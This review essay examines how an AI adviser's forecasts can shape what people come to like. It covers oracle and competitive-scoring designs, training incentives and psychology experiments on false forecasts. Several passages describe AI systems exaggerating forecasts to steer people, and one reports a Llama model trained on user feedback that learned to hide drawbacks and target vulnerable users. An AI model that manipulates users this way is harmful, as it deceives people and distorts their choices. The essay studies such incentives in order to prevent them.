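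This method needs at least two people who are similar enough to count as repetitions. It also scores every self-consistent forecast equally well. On the S-shaped curve, the adviser could still choose either 15% or 85%. On the straight curve, it would honestly announce 50%, which still influences Ana.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, take away the reward for influence altogether. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI that does nothing except answer questions. On a small random share of occasions, nobody reads its answer. An automatic system stores the answer, waits to see what happens and scores it. On all other occasions people read the answer, but the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever happens. Its reward is therefore

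R = E × S

where E is 1 if the answer goes unread and 0 otherwise, and S is the score from a proper scoring rule. Since an unread answer can't influence anyone, the oracle does best by announcing what would happen if nobody read it.

For Ana, that forecast is 30%, her chance of loving boats if the adviser says nothing. Reading it raises her chance to 38%, so the forecast is wrong about what will happen. But she learns from it how likely she was to love boats without the adviser's influence, which may be what she wanted to know.

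Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the difference with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If investors read a prediction, the company earned 70% of its undisturbed profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. A self-consistent prediction would have been 10.5. With training, the network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones.

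The design works only if the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic scoring and the question is precise enough for a machine to settle. It also requires that, when an answer goes unread, nobody asks a second oracle the same question. Otherwise, the first oracle could be predicting the effect of the second one's answer.

People must also test the thing in question when nobody has read the answer. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an oracle can learn to predict whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors sometimes give the treatment without having read the prediction. Similarly, someone would have to get people like Ana into a workshop without telling them that they will love it. Otherwise the adviser would learn mainly that people rarely take up boatbuilding unprompted.

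### Making two advisers compete

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) lets a person read every forecast but makes the advisers compete. Each adviser predicts what would happen under each option, and the person then chooses an option.

A single adviser could abuse this arrangement. Suppose Ana has a 50% chance of loving boats if she tries them and a 25% chance of loving beekeeping. If the adviser forecasts honestly, she tries boats, and its expected squared error is 0.25. If it instead gives 20% for boats and 25% for beekeeping, it steers her to beekeeping, the worse option, and its expected error falls to about 0.19. Its forecast about beekeeping is correct, and nobody tests its forecast about boats. Boeken and colleagues give these numbers for an abstract version of the problem, adapted from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm.

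Hudson's remedy is to score each of two advisers by its own accuracy minus the other's. Steering Ana towards a predictable pursuit then makes both advisers more accurate, which gives neither an advantage. If both understate her chance of loving boats, either can improve its score by telling the truth. If Ana judges each pursuit by the more favourable of the two forecasts, an adviser that honestly gives 50% for boats leads her to choose them. Its expected error is 0.25, while the rival that said 20% has an expected error of 0.34.

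Hudson proves that if both advisers know the true chances and neither can gain by changing its forecasts, the person chooses the option she would have chosen had she known those chances herself. Hudson also shows that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike and both advisers alike, only this zero-sum kind works, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

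In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained neural networks to account for how their predictions affected a decision-maker's choice. Without competition, the networks became very accurate about the chosen action but much less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's gains levelled off. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and gains both kept rising. When a network had already learned to steer choices, zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of it stopped this behavior faster than removing the reward for steering did.

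The design works only if a forecast affects the outcome solely through the person's choice. This is a serious limitation for advice about what someone will love. After Ana has chosen boats, the forecast can still affect whether she loves them through her expectations, self-image and effort, and zero-sum scoring doesn't guarantee that the adviser will be honest about those effects.

Competition might still help a little. Suppose Ana has already chosen boats, hears two advisers and responds to the average of their forecasts along her usual curve. If both say 50%, neither gains by exaggerating. If one switched to 100%, her chance would rise to only 65%, which is closer to the other's forecast. But if Ana listens to only one of them, that adviser can use its influence to make its rival wrong. By saying 100%, it raises her chance to 80%, which is closer to its own forecast than to the rival's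 50%.

### Training on the past and training on people's responses

Whether a real AI system has any of these incentives depends on how its developers train it. Many language models learn to forecast from questions whose answers are already known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that its developers rewarded with the negative Brier score. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *FutureWorld* that the model's training data covered more than 110,000 resolved events from the betting site Polymarket. A forecast made during this kind of training can't change what has already happened, so exaggeration only makes the score worse.

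A proper scoring rule doesn't fully determine what a model learns, even on past events. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five such rules as rewards for the same language model. In theory, all five reward honest forecasts, but the resulting models behaved differently. Training on the Brier score produced the best Brier score, while training on the logarithmic score produced the best calibration.

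A model could also learn a general habit from past events that becomes harmful when people read its forecasts. Hudson lists this among the ways the incentive could arise, along with models that search for the prediction with the best expected score. In one evaluation in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), the instructions explain a Brier-type rule and tell the model to maximise its score. Honesty is the best way to do that for a past event, but in Ana's case a model that understood its influence would score better by announcing 0% or 100%.

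Other developers train models on events that happen after the forecast. In Han and colleagues' system, language models answer questions each evening about the following day, such as whether Dallas will reach a certain temperature. About 24 hours later, the system looks up the results, rewards each forecast with its negative squared error and updates the models. Three small models improved over eight days of training. Their forecasts had no effect on the temperature in Dallas, but if developers used the same procedure on forecasts about their readers, the readers' responses to the forecasts would affect the reward.

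Even then, the adviser's forecast would depend heavily on how it learns. If it starts by telling people like Ana 30% and repeatedly refits its forecast to the latest outcomes, the forecast will climb to 50%, as the previous section showed. If it instead tries slightly different forecasts and keeps those that score better, the forecast will fall, because on Ana's curve every small step down from 30% improves the expected score. It will end up telling people that they have no chance of loving boats or, if it starts at 60%, that they are certain to love them.

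### Evidence from trained systems

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran an early test of whether learning systems exploit their influence. They gave small models a prediction task with a loophole in which predicting one number badly made another number less variable, and so easier to predict, on the next round. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its current error, almost never used the loophole. Many did after the researchers added population-based training, which runs many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best.

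They then simulated a news service whose readers became more interested in the topics it recommended. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also changed the readers' interests faster and further. Moving models between copies of the environment, so that no model could benefit from its own influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work in the news simulation. Krueger and colleagues had built the readers' changing interests into the simulation, so the experiment shows that the training method can increase such drift, but not how readily real readers change.

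A company could create similar selection pressure unintentionally by testing several versions of an adviser and keeping the one with the best accuracy record. On Ana's straight curve, a version that told everyone 100% would score better than an honest one. A calibration check would catch this, because only 80% of its clients would come to love boats. But on the S-shaped curve, a version that announced about 85% would pass the check and have half the squared error of an equally honest version that announced 50%.

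No published experiment appears to have rewarded a language model for accurate forecasts about people who then read them. In the closest test, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Meta's Llama-3-8B to earn higher ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share who went ahead.

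Unlike the Brier score, ratings reward the adviser for influence in one direction. An adviser rewarded with thumbs-up has no reason to put Ana off boats if she would be happy on one long enough to leave a good rating. In a separate therapy-like setting, Williams and colleagues found that when only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and mostly behaved well with everyone else. They concede that the experiment on trying harmful things was unrealistic. The results show what this kind of training can teach a model but don't measure how often commercial systems learn it.

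Some developers already avoid training directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot whose developers built models to predict whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. They judged these predictions too easy to game for direct reinforcement learning. For example, users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery was common. The developers used the predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies.

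*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week live trial that year of a chatbot trained partly on how users behave. About 6,700 users had the new version and about 6,700 had the existing one. With the new version, the share of users who came back the next day was 2.15 percentage points higher, and the share who came back within three days was 3.12 points higher. The new version had also been trained to favour conversations in which users gained insight, but the share of conversations with signs of insight rose by only 0.24 points, which could easily have been chance. Reports of positive changes in users' lives did not rise significantly either.

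## Laboratory experiments in which people are told what they like

How much an adviser could gain by exaggerating depends on how strongly people respond to what it tells them. Psychologists have measured such responses by telling people false things about their own tastes. Suppose researchers give a made-up forecast to a random half of a group and tell the other half nothing. The second half provides the silent baseline, which is how often the forecast comes true for people who don't hear it. If it comes true more often in the first half, the difference reflects the forecast's influence rather than insight into those people's tastes, because the forecast was made up and the halves were chosen at random.

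### Students who had supposedly loved asparagus

In *Asparagus, a Love Story*, Laney, Morris and colleagues (2008) gave students false information about their childhoods. In the first of two experiments, 128 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, filled in questionnaires for what they thought was a study of food and personality. They rated from 1 to 8 how sure they were that various things had happened to them before age ten, including loving asparagus the first time they tried it. They also rated how likely they would be to order each of 32 restaurant dishes, including sautéed asparagus.

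A week later each student received a profile of their early tastes, which a computer had supposedly worked out from their answers. Every profile listed disliking spinach, enjoying fried food and feeling happy when a classmate brought sweets to school. The profiles of 63 students, selected at random, also listed loving cooked asparagus, and the researchers asked these students to imagine where this had happened and who was with them. The other 65 students read nothing about asparagus.

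Laney and colleagues wanted to study false beliefs, so they excluded 31 students who were already fairly sure they had loved asparagus as children. That left 46 students with the asparagus profile and 51 controls. Confidence in the childhood event rose by an average of 2.6 points in the profile group and 0.2 points among the controls. The researchers counted 22 of the 46 (48%) as believers, because their confidence had risen and they later reported either remembering the event or believing it had happened. Believers rated their current liking for asparagus at 6.14 out of 8 on average, compared with 3.84 for the controls. Fourteen of the controls and none of the believers said they would not buy asparagus at any price.

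The comparison has a serious weakness. Random assignment made the two full groups comparable, but the believers then selected themselves from one of them. Suppose the profile had no effect on anybody's tastes, and half the students in each group rate asparagus at 6 and half at 2. Students who like asparagus will find it easier to accept that they loved it as children. If they all become believers and the others don't, the believers will average 6 and the controls 4.

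Laney and colleagues partly answer this. Before seeing the profile, the believers were not significantly more interested than the controls in ordering the asparagus dish, and afterwards only the believers' interest rose. But a student could count as a believer only if she gave a higher answer to one question about asparagus in the second session than in the first. A student who happened to like asparagus more that week could meet this condition and also raise her answer about the restaurant dish.

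The second experiment, with 103 students at the University of Washington, allows a rough check. After similar exclusions, 21 of the 40 students with the asparagus profile counted as believers. They again reported liking asparagus more than the controls did, though their interest in ordering it did not change significantly. The students also rated how appetising a photograph of asparagus was. Believers gave it 5.10, controls 4.00, and non-believers, who had rejected the suggestion, 2.63. Believers and non-believers together averaged 3.93, almost the same as the controls. The combined group did find the photograph slightly less disgusting than the controls did, at 2.77 compared with 3.24.

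When Laney and colleagues compared the full groups, they found no significant difference in liking or intentions in either experiment. They infer that the suggestion affects only people who come to believe it. But they would have found the same result if the profile had changed students' beliefs about their childhoods but not their tastes. Politeness probably doesn't explain the false beliefs, since believers scored no higher than non-believers on a test of wanting to make a good impression. All the students answered within minutes of reading the profile, and neither experiment had them eat asparagus.

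### Altered predictions of people's own ratings

A stronger set of experiments compared whole groups and gave people forecasts about themselves. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) studied recommender systems, software that predicts how much each customer will like a film or a song. Details of the experiments had appeared earlier in *Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems*, a workshop volume edited by Felfernig, Chen and Mandl (2011).

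In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most of them saw a message giving the rating that a recommender system supposedly expected from them. The researchers had assigned this number, always 1.5 or 4.5, at random. Some saw the message before the episode and some afterwards, just before rating it. Others saw it before the episode with a warning that the system was at an early stage of development and its prediction was tentative. People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars on average.

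| Prediction shown | Before the episode | After the episode | Before the episode, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 stars | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 stars | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.83 |
| Difference | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The false predictions clearly pulled ratings towards them. With the warning, the difference was small enough to be chance, and Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people respond to how reliable the system seems as well as to the number. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each group had only about 30 people, and the spread of their ratings implies that a drop from 0.70 to 0.25 would happen by chance roughly one time in five. Viewers who saw the low prediction of 1.5 also rated the show about as badly with the warning as without it.

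The second experiment used a real recommender system. The system predicted how each of 197 people would rate a programme they had not seen, based on their ratings of other programmes. One group saw the true prediction, one saw it raised by 1.5 stars, one saw it lowered by 1.5 stars, and one saw no prediction. Ratings were 0.40 stars above the true prediction in the raised group and 0.12 below it in the lowered group. They were 0.13 above it in the group that saw the true prediction and 0.14 above it in the group that saw none.

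Accurate predictions made no difference to the average. This makes sense if people move part of the way from their own opinion towards the number they see, because an accurate number is already close to their opinion. Researchers need false forecasts for the same reason. An adviser that always predicted people's opinions correctly would have little visible influence, even over very suggestible clients.

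In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes and then read 40 more with predictions attached. Ten of these predictions were genuine, and the researchers had shifted the other thirty up or down by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars. Each star of alteration moved people's ratings by about 0.35 stars, and the relationship was nearly linear. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022), a later review by the same group, gives 0.35 as the general size of the effect and reports that it appears for films, television, songs and jokes. The effect was smaller for television in the second experiment, where predictions three stars apart produced ratings 0.52 stars apart, or about 0.17 stars per star.

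These numbers are slopes of a response curve for ratings, not for the chance of loving something. They are well below the 0.6 assumed for Ana, but still large enough to mislead a company that checks its own predictions. If a system predicts one star too high and this raises people's ratings by 0.35 stars, the prediction will look only 0.65 stars too high. If the company retrains the system on those ratings, some of the error will remain.

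### Attempts to remove the pull

Adomavicius and colleagues call this effect preference pollution, because systems treat people's ratings as their true tastes. In an experiment the review describes, participants bought digital songs at prices they named, between 0 and 99 cents. Raising the displayed prediction by one star raised what they were willing to pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. This result weakens the objection that people copied the number only because nothing depended on their answer.

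Correcting the ratings afterwards has not worked well. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) tested an algorithm that adjusted ratings known to be biased, and found this approach very problematic, probably because the bias varies so much between people and between items. *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* simulated the effects of biased ratings over time. The system's predictions became less accurate, and users ended up with less relevant and less varied items. Large biases did disproportionate harm, and unpopular items were affected more than popular ones. Past ratings alone were unlikely to be enough to reverse these effects.

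Changing how a prediction is displayed can reduce its effect on people's ratings. *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) compared seven ways of showing people a prediction for a joke, including exact numbers, stars, graphical bars and a simple binary signal. The researchers raised some predictions by one star and lowered others by one star. Ratings given after raised and lowered predictions differed by 0.80 stars with exact numbers and 0.45 stars with the binary signal, and no display removed the difference. A second experiment also varied the format in which people gave their ratings, and predictions had a stronger effect when both used the same format.

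Only leaving out the predicted ratings seems to have got rid of the effect. In *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues examined the lists of suggestions that many websites show. According to the group's review, lists with predicted ratings shifted people's own ratings as usual, while lists without predicted ratings had no detectable effect. So merely learning that a system had picked something for them did not make people rate it more highly.

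An adviser could therefore suggest that Ana try boats without telling her how much she will enjoy them. She would still go to the workshop, and what she said about it afterwards would be better evidence of her taste. But people often want to know how likely they are to enjoy something before they give up their weekends for it, and an adviser that withheld its forecast would be less useful. Adomavicius and colleagues leave open whether people can use a prediction to choose something and then ignore that prediction when they judge what they chose.

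### Whether the experience changes or only the rating

A person who sees a high predicted rating may enjoy the programme more, which is an expectation effect, or she may enjoy it no more than she otherwise would but still rate it higher. The second possibility is usually attributed to anchoring, the tendency for estimates to stay close to a recently considered number. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People gave higher estimates after a high spin, although they knew that the wheel had nothing to do with Africa.

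Timing can help show whether a prediction changed an experience or only how a person remembered, judged or reported it. A prediction shown after the experience cannot change how it felt at the time. In the situation-comedy experiment, a prediction shown after the episode moved ratings about as much as one shown beforehand, and the small difference could easily have been chance. Much of the effect must therefore have arisen after people finished watching. Seeing the prediction first may also have changed how much some viewers enjoyed the programme, but the experiment produced no evidence that this added much.

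In *Try it, you'll like it*, Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006) used the same idea and got the opposite result. They offered pub customers ordinary beer and "MIT brew", a version with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group never learned about the vinegar, another was told before tasting, and a third was told after tasting but before choosing a favourite. People who knew about the vinegar before tasting liked the MIT brew significantly less than those who never found out, but people who were told after tasting did not.

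If the drinkers had only thought that they ought not to like vinegar in beer, learning about it after tasting should have put them off too. The natural explanation is that expecting vinegar changed the taste, but the people in the third group may instead have already made up their minds and been reluctant to change them. If expectation did change the taste, it is harder to settle how. In *The Effects of Expectations on Perception*, Tyler Williams distinguishes a direct effect, in which the senses or the brain process the same beer differently, from indirect ones, such as a change in how much attention the drinker pays. A drinker who looks for vinegar may notice a real flavour that others miss.

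The two results can be reconciled. Being told that a beer contains vinegar gives a drinker something to notice as she drinks. A predicted rating doesn't describe the programme, but it suggests an answer when the viewer is asked for her own rating. "You will love building boats" could have both effects. It might lead Ana to notice the smell of the wood in the workshop, and it might give her an answer when a friend later asks whether she is enjoying herself.

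Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023), in *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, found the second effect in a task where there was nothing to like or dislike. They asked 246 people to judge quality by moving a slider, and paid them more for being closer to the true value. Some people first saw a suggested rating at the very top of the scale, which could never be correct, and they rated too high even though they earned less by doing so. A suggestion at the bottom made no difference. In the situation-comedy experiment the low prediction had the clearer effect, so whether high or low suggestions have more influence seems to depend on the task.

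Anchoring is less well understood than its fame suggests. The usual explanation is that people start from the number they have seen, adjust away from it and stop too soon. If so, they should end up closer to that number when they have less time. Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, did not find this in four studies with 898 people. In two of the studies, which departed from the classic procedure, anchoring disappeared altogether. The explanation also fits recommender systems poorly, because it assumes that people are unsure of the answer, and someone who has just read a joke should have a fair idea of whether it was funny.

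People may be less sure of what they like than they appear. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2006) reports three studies in which some people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. If Ana is unsure what she thinks of her first month of boatbuilding, the adviser's forecast may help to settle her opinion, and she would have no earlier opinion for it to distort.

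For enjoyment, the difference between a changed experience and a changed rating is fairly clear, because enjoyment occurs during the afternoons. The difference is less clear for endorsement, because Ana makes that judgement later and a forecast could change it without changing how any afternoon felt. Viewers whose ratings moved towards a prediction may also have sincerely believed the ratings they gave.

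### Being told what one chose and what one is like

Some experiments mislead people about their own past choices. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and picked the one they preferred. The researchers secretly switched the samples, then asked the shoppers to try their supposed choice again and explain it. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Many explained why they preferred a jam they had just turned down.

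In 2014 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues tested whether this kind of mistake affects later preferences. People picked the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes handed them the other one as if it were their choice. When people saw the same pairs again, they were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. This is better evidence of a changed preference than a rating on a scale, because people had no false number to copy. But the faces mattered little to them, and they made the second choice soon after the first.

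An adviser often does something similar when it gives reasons for a forecast. It might tell Ana that she has always been happiest working with her hands. If this is slightly untrue and she believes it, she may start to make choices based on a past she did not have, as Laney's students supposedly did with asparagus.

Self-labelling, in which people accept a description of themselves and then act to match it, could explain such changes. Summers, Smith and Reczek explained the effect of targeted advertisements this way, but found that an advertisement changed how people saw themselves only when the label plausibly fitted something they had already done.

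This limit makes it harder to distinguish an adviser that detects a fit from one that produces it. An adviser that knows Ana well can choose labels she will recognise, so the knowledge that helps it find a suitable pursuit also helps it persuade her. A forecast invented by somebody who knew nothing about her would probably influence her less, so laboratory experiments that assign forecasts at random may underestimate how much influence a well-informed adviser could have.

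Self-labelling does not seem necessary for the effects on ratings. The review by Adomavicius and colleagues describes an experiment with jokes in which some people saw a personal prediction and others saw the average rating from other users. Both moved people's ratings toward the number shown by about the same amount, although an average contains no information about the particular person reading it. When people saw both numbers, the combined effect was not the sum of the two separate effects, but the personal prediction seemed to have more influence.

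### When people move away from the forecast

A forecast can also push people's judgements away from what it predicts. Psychologists call this contrast, and they call movement towards an expectation assimilation. Contrast is most likely when the experience falls far short of what a person expected. For example, people who had read the misleading food labels mentioned earlier rated the food slightly lower than people who had read an accurate label.

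Guo, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Assimilation and Contrast*, argue that a displayed rating pulls people towards it when it is close to what they would otherwise think and pushes them away when it is far from it, and that earlier research on recommender systems had found only one of these effects. A laboratory experiment supported their proposal. The straight-line relationship that Adomavicius and colleagues found for jokes is compatible with it, because they never altered a prediction by more than 1.5 stars, so nobody was shown a five-star prediction for a joke they would have thought terrible.

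With contrast, a higher forecast would lower Ana's chance of loving boats over part of the response curve. If the adviser tells her that boatbuilding will be the great passion of her life, an ordinary afternoon of sanding may feel like a failure. An adviser rewarded for accuracy would then have less to gain by exaggerating. This protection against exaggeration would be weaker for a pursuit she already finds fairly pleasant, because a high forecast would not be far enough from the truth to disappoint her.

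People may also resist a forecast because they dislike being told what they want. Gavan Fitzsimons and Donald Lehmann reported in 2004 that when unrequested recommendations contradicted people's first impressions, some people deliberately chose against the advice. The joke experiment gives only weak evidence of such resistance. The correlation between the alteration and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so a few people's ratings moved slightly against the predictions. With only 40 jokes per person, chance alone could produce some negative correlations.

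This kind of resistance depends on people noticing the influence. A woman who resents her adviser's confidence can avoid boatyards, but the viewers who rated a situation comedy had no obvious reason to suspect the number on the screen. People who resist an instruction might still shift their preferences towards a prediction.

### From one rating to a way of life

Random assignment lets these experiments show, as no adviser's record can, that a forecast with no insight behind it can still change what people say they like, and sometimes what they pay or choose. The evidence is good for ratings given within minutes but much weaker for lasting effects. Adomavicius and colleagues note in their review that hardly anyone has checked whether the effect lasts a day, a week or a month.

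A forecast's effect could be weaker or stronger over a year of boatbuilding than in these experiments. Ana would spend hundreds of hours in the workshop, and in each she would learn something about boats that did not come from the adviser. A viewer who sees one episode has no such chance to correct a first impression. But unlike a number next to a joke, a forecast about a way of life can keep her going through the dull months until she becomes skilled, and an adviser she talks to every day can repeat it.

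A proper test would give some people a false forecast about a pursuit and others none, get both groups to take it up, and ask them a year or two later whether they were glad they had. Their answers would need an independent check, such as whether they carried on after moving to a town where nobody knew about the forecast. Few ethics committees would allow researchers to steer people into a vocation with a false forecast. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, joke that, ethics aside, psychologists "would have a field day" tampering with people's careers. Companies have been less cautious, and at least one dating site has told badly matched users that they were well suited to see how they would get on.

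## Experiments in which an AI is said to predict a person's choices

An AI adviser might influence Ana partly because she believes that it can predict her. The rating experiments could not isolate this belief, because they also gave people a number to copy. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, came closer to isolating it in four preregistered studies with 1,305 people. In three of them, people chose without first learning the AI's supposed prediction. There was also no working predictor, so any effect came from the idea of being predicted.

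### A sure dollar and an uncertain box

The task has two boxes. A person may take both boxes or only Box B, and she keeps what she finds. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI predicted that she would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Before choosing, she learns that the AI has already made its prediction, and her choice cannot change what the boxes hold.

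| The AI's earlier prediction | She takes only Box B | She takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $4 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only Box B, whatever the AI predicted. But if the AI predicts well, most people who take only Box B will leave with $3, and most who take both will leave with $1. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the original version, known as Newcomb's problem, in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about the right choice.

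In the first study, 100 people heard that an AI would make the prediction and saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor. Another 100 saw a wheel that supposedly set the contents at random. Of the people in the AI group, 41% chose only Box B, compared with 26% in the wheel group. The robot in fact "predicted" Box B for everyone, so each of those 41 people left with $3 but could have had $4.

The second study, with 601 people, found a larger difference. When a random generator filled the box, 15.3% took only Box B. When people only read that an AI system had made the prediction, 45% did. Another group first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which asked about a recent expensive purchase, luck and regret. It was instructed to make people feel understood and to finish by claiming to know what they would do next. In that group 42% took only Box B, so the chat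 did not add to the effect of reading that an AI system had made the prediction.

Naito and Shirado gave people no information about how accurate the AI was. After choosing, people guessed on average that the AI would match their choice about 62 or 63 times in 100, compared with about 50 for the random generator. They expected the AI to predict better than the random generator without having seen it make a correct prediction. Ana may likewise expect an adviser to predict her choices better than chance, even if it has never said anything to her.

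### Treating one's own choice as a sign

Naito and Shirado attribute the result to two beliefs. A person may believe that the AI can tell what she expects to do, and that she will act as she expects. She can then treat her choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If she takes only Box B, the AI probably predicted that, and the $3 is probably there. Philosophers call this evidential reasoning. In causal reasoning, she considers only what her choice can bring about, which favours taking both boxes because the contents are already fixed.

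They do not call the choice irrational, because someone who accepts this link can expect to earn more by taking only Box B. Suppose she thinks the AI is right 90% of the time. By evidential reasoning, Box B alone is worth 0.9 × $3 = $2.70 on average, while both boxes are worth $1 + 0.1 × $3 = $1.30.

The numbers people gave fit this explanation less well. If p is the AI's accuracy, evidential reasoning favours one box only when

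3p > 1 + 3(1 − p)

which means that p must be above two thirds. At 62%, one box is worth $1.86 and both are worth $2.14, so even an evidential reasoner with the average belief should take both. Some people will have believed in the AI more than the average, but those who took one box did not rate its accuracy significantly higher than those who took both. Naito and Shirado attribute the difference in choices to how closely people tie their actions to what they expect to do. Their statistical model estimated a stronger tie with the AI than with the random generator, but gave only an 82.6% probability that this difference was real.

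People's written explanations of their choices suggest mixed motives. One person reasoned as the theory describes, giving up the safe option because the AI was probably accurate. Others tried to outwit the AI. They thought it would see them as cautious and expect them to take both boxes, so they took only Box B. This makes no sense as a way to earn money, because a prediction of both boxes would have left Box B empty. They behaved like the contrarian version of Ana, but the experiment counted them with the people who had deferred to the AI.

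### Job interviews and data coupons

In the third study, 303 people read three everyday versions of the problem. In one, a company has already interviewed them and made its final decision, based on a prediction of whether they would pursue interviews elsewhere, and they must decide whether to accept an interview with a second company. The other versions concerned a free mobile-data coupon and paid tasks on a freelancing site. Across the three versions, people gave up the extra option in 10.6% of cases with no predictor, 26.7% with an AI predictor and 36.6% with a human expert predictor.

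A personnel manager with years of experience had more influence than the AI, so AI has no special influence over people here. Some people said they disliked companies using AI for such decisions. However, the choices were hypothetical, and at least one person seems to have misunderstood the scenario. They wrote that the AI would screen them out if they applied for both tasks, although the scenario had explained that the screening was over.

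None of the four studies measured a preference in the sense that matters for Ana. Naito and Shirado recorded what people chose, how accurate they thought the predictor was and, in some studies, which choice they considered more rational. People took Box B because they thought it would contain $3, not because they had come to like the box itself, and they would presumably have dropped it if they had learned it was empty.

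### A fixed prediction that became more accurate

The fourth study did show its 201 participants the AI's predictions, but only after they had chosen. They played five rounds and also learned their earnings after each one. The AI always predicted Box B alone for about half of them and both boxes for the rest. The predictions were arbitrary, yet their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling dynamic.

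The rise came entirely from people for whom the AI always predicted both boxes. Its accuracy with them rose from 48.5% to 69.3%. In the other group, the share taking only Box B did not change significantly, and the overall figures imply that the AI's accuracy fell from about 53% to 49%.

The payoffs could explain this asymmetry more simply. When the AI always predicted both boxes, Box B was always empty. Anyone who took it alone earned nothing, and could earn a dollar in the next round by taking both. When the AI always predicted Box B alone, that box always held $3. Taking both would have paid $4, but someone who had just earned $3 had little reason to experiment. People who repeated choices that earned money and abandoned those that didn't would produce roughly the observed pattern in both groups, even if they ignored the predictions.

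Learning could therefore account for the whole rise, though the study can't show that it did. In the group with the full Box B, any influence of the prediction would have worked against the incentive of the extra dollar, and the two may have cancelled out. A useful control group would play five rounds with an empty Box B and hear nothing about a prediction. If they switched to taking both boxes just as quickly, the prediction would have had no influence beyond emptying the box. Naito and Shirado left out a random generator because it could not keep indicating the same choice without deceiving people.

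The rise in accuracy is still an example of a self-fulfilling forecast, but it resembles the case of the bank that predicts default and therefore charges a high interest rate. A prediction that a participant would take both boxes left Box B empty, so taking both was the only way to earn anything. Ana's adviser doesn't control what boatbuilding offers her, so the result is little evidence of whether its forecast could make her love boats.

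Some people kept taking only Box B even when it was always empty. In the last round 30.6% did so, twice the share in the second study's random condition. Naito and Shirado take this as a sign that people keep believing in the AI after it has failed repeatedly. But nobody had told these people that the AI would not learn from them. A person who expected it to learn might sensibly give up a dollar for a few rounds to teach it that she takes one box, and then collect $3 each time. Research that Naito and Shirado cite has found that people change their behaviour to train an AI.

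### Who believes an AI's forecast about themselves

People also find an AI's forecasts about them convincing when the forecasts aren't based on any information about them. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people answered questions about their birth date and personality, then played a ten-round investment game. They then read three forecasts of how they would invest in future, supposedly one each from astrology, the personality test, and an AI that had analysed their play. The researchers had written the forecasts in advance, and randomly told half the participants that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns and the other half that they were impulsive and would earn less than average.

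People rated the AI's forecast as more valid than the astrological one, by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale, and about as valid as the one from the personality test. Those who believed in paranormal phenomena, thought well of AI or were interested in their own investing found the AI more convincing, while older and more conscientious people found it less convincing. Neither an analytical style of thinking nor familiarity with AI reliably affected how valid the forecast seemed. In the two-box task, people who knew more about AI were more likely to take only Box B, so teaching people about AI may not make them resist its forecasts.

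Lee and colleagues also found that people who believed the astrological forecast tended to believe the AI, and they compare trust in AI to superstition. This finding is weaker evidence of superstition than it sounds, because the forecasts made nearly identical claims apart from an opening remark about the Moon or about clicks and likes. Someone who really does keep her emotions out of her investments had a good reason to agree with all of them.

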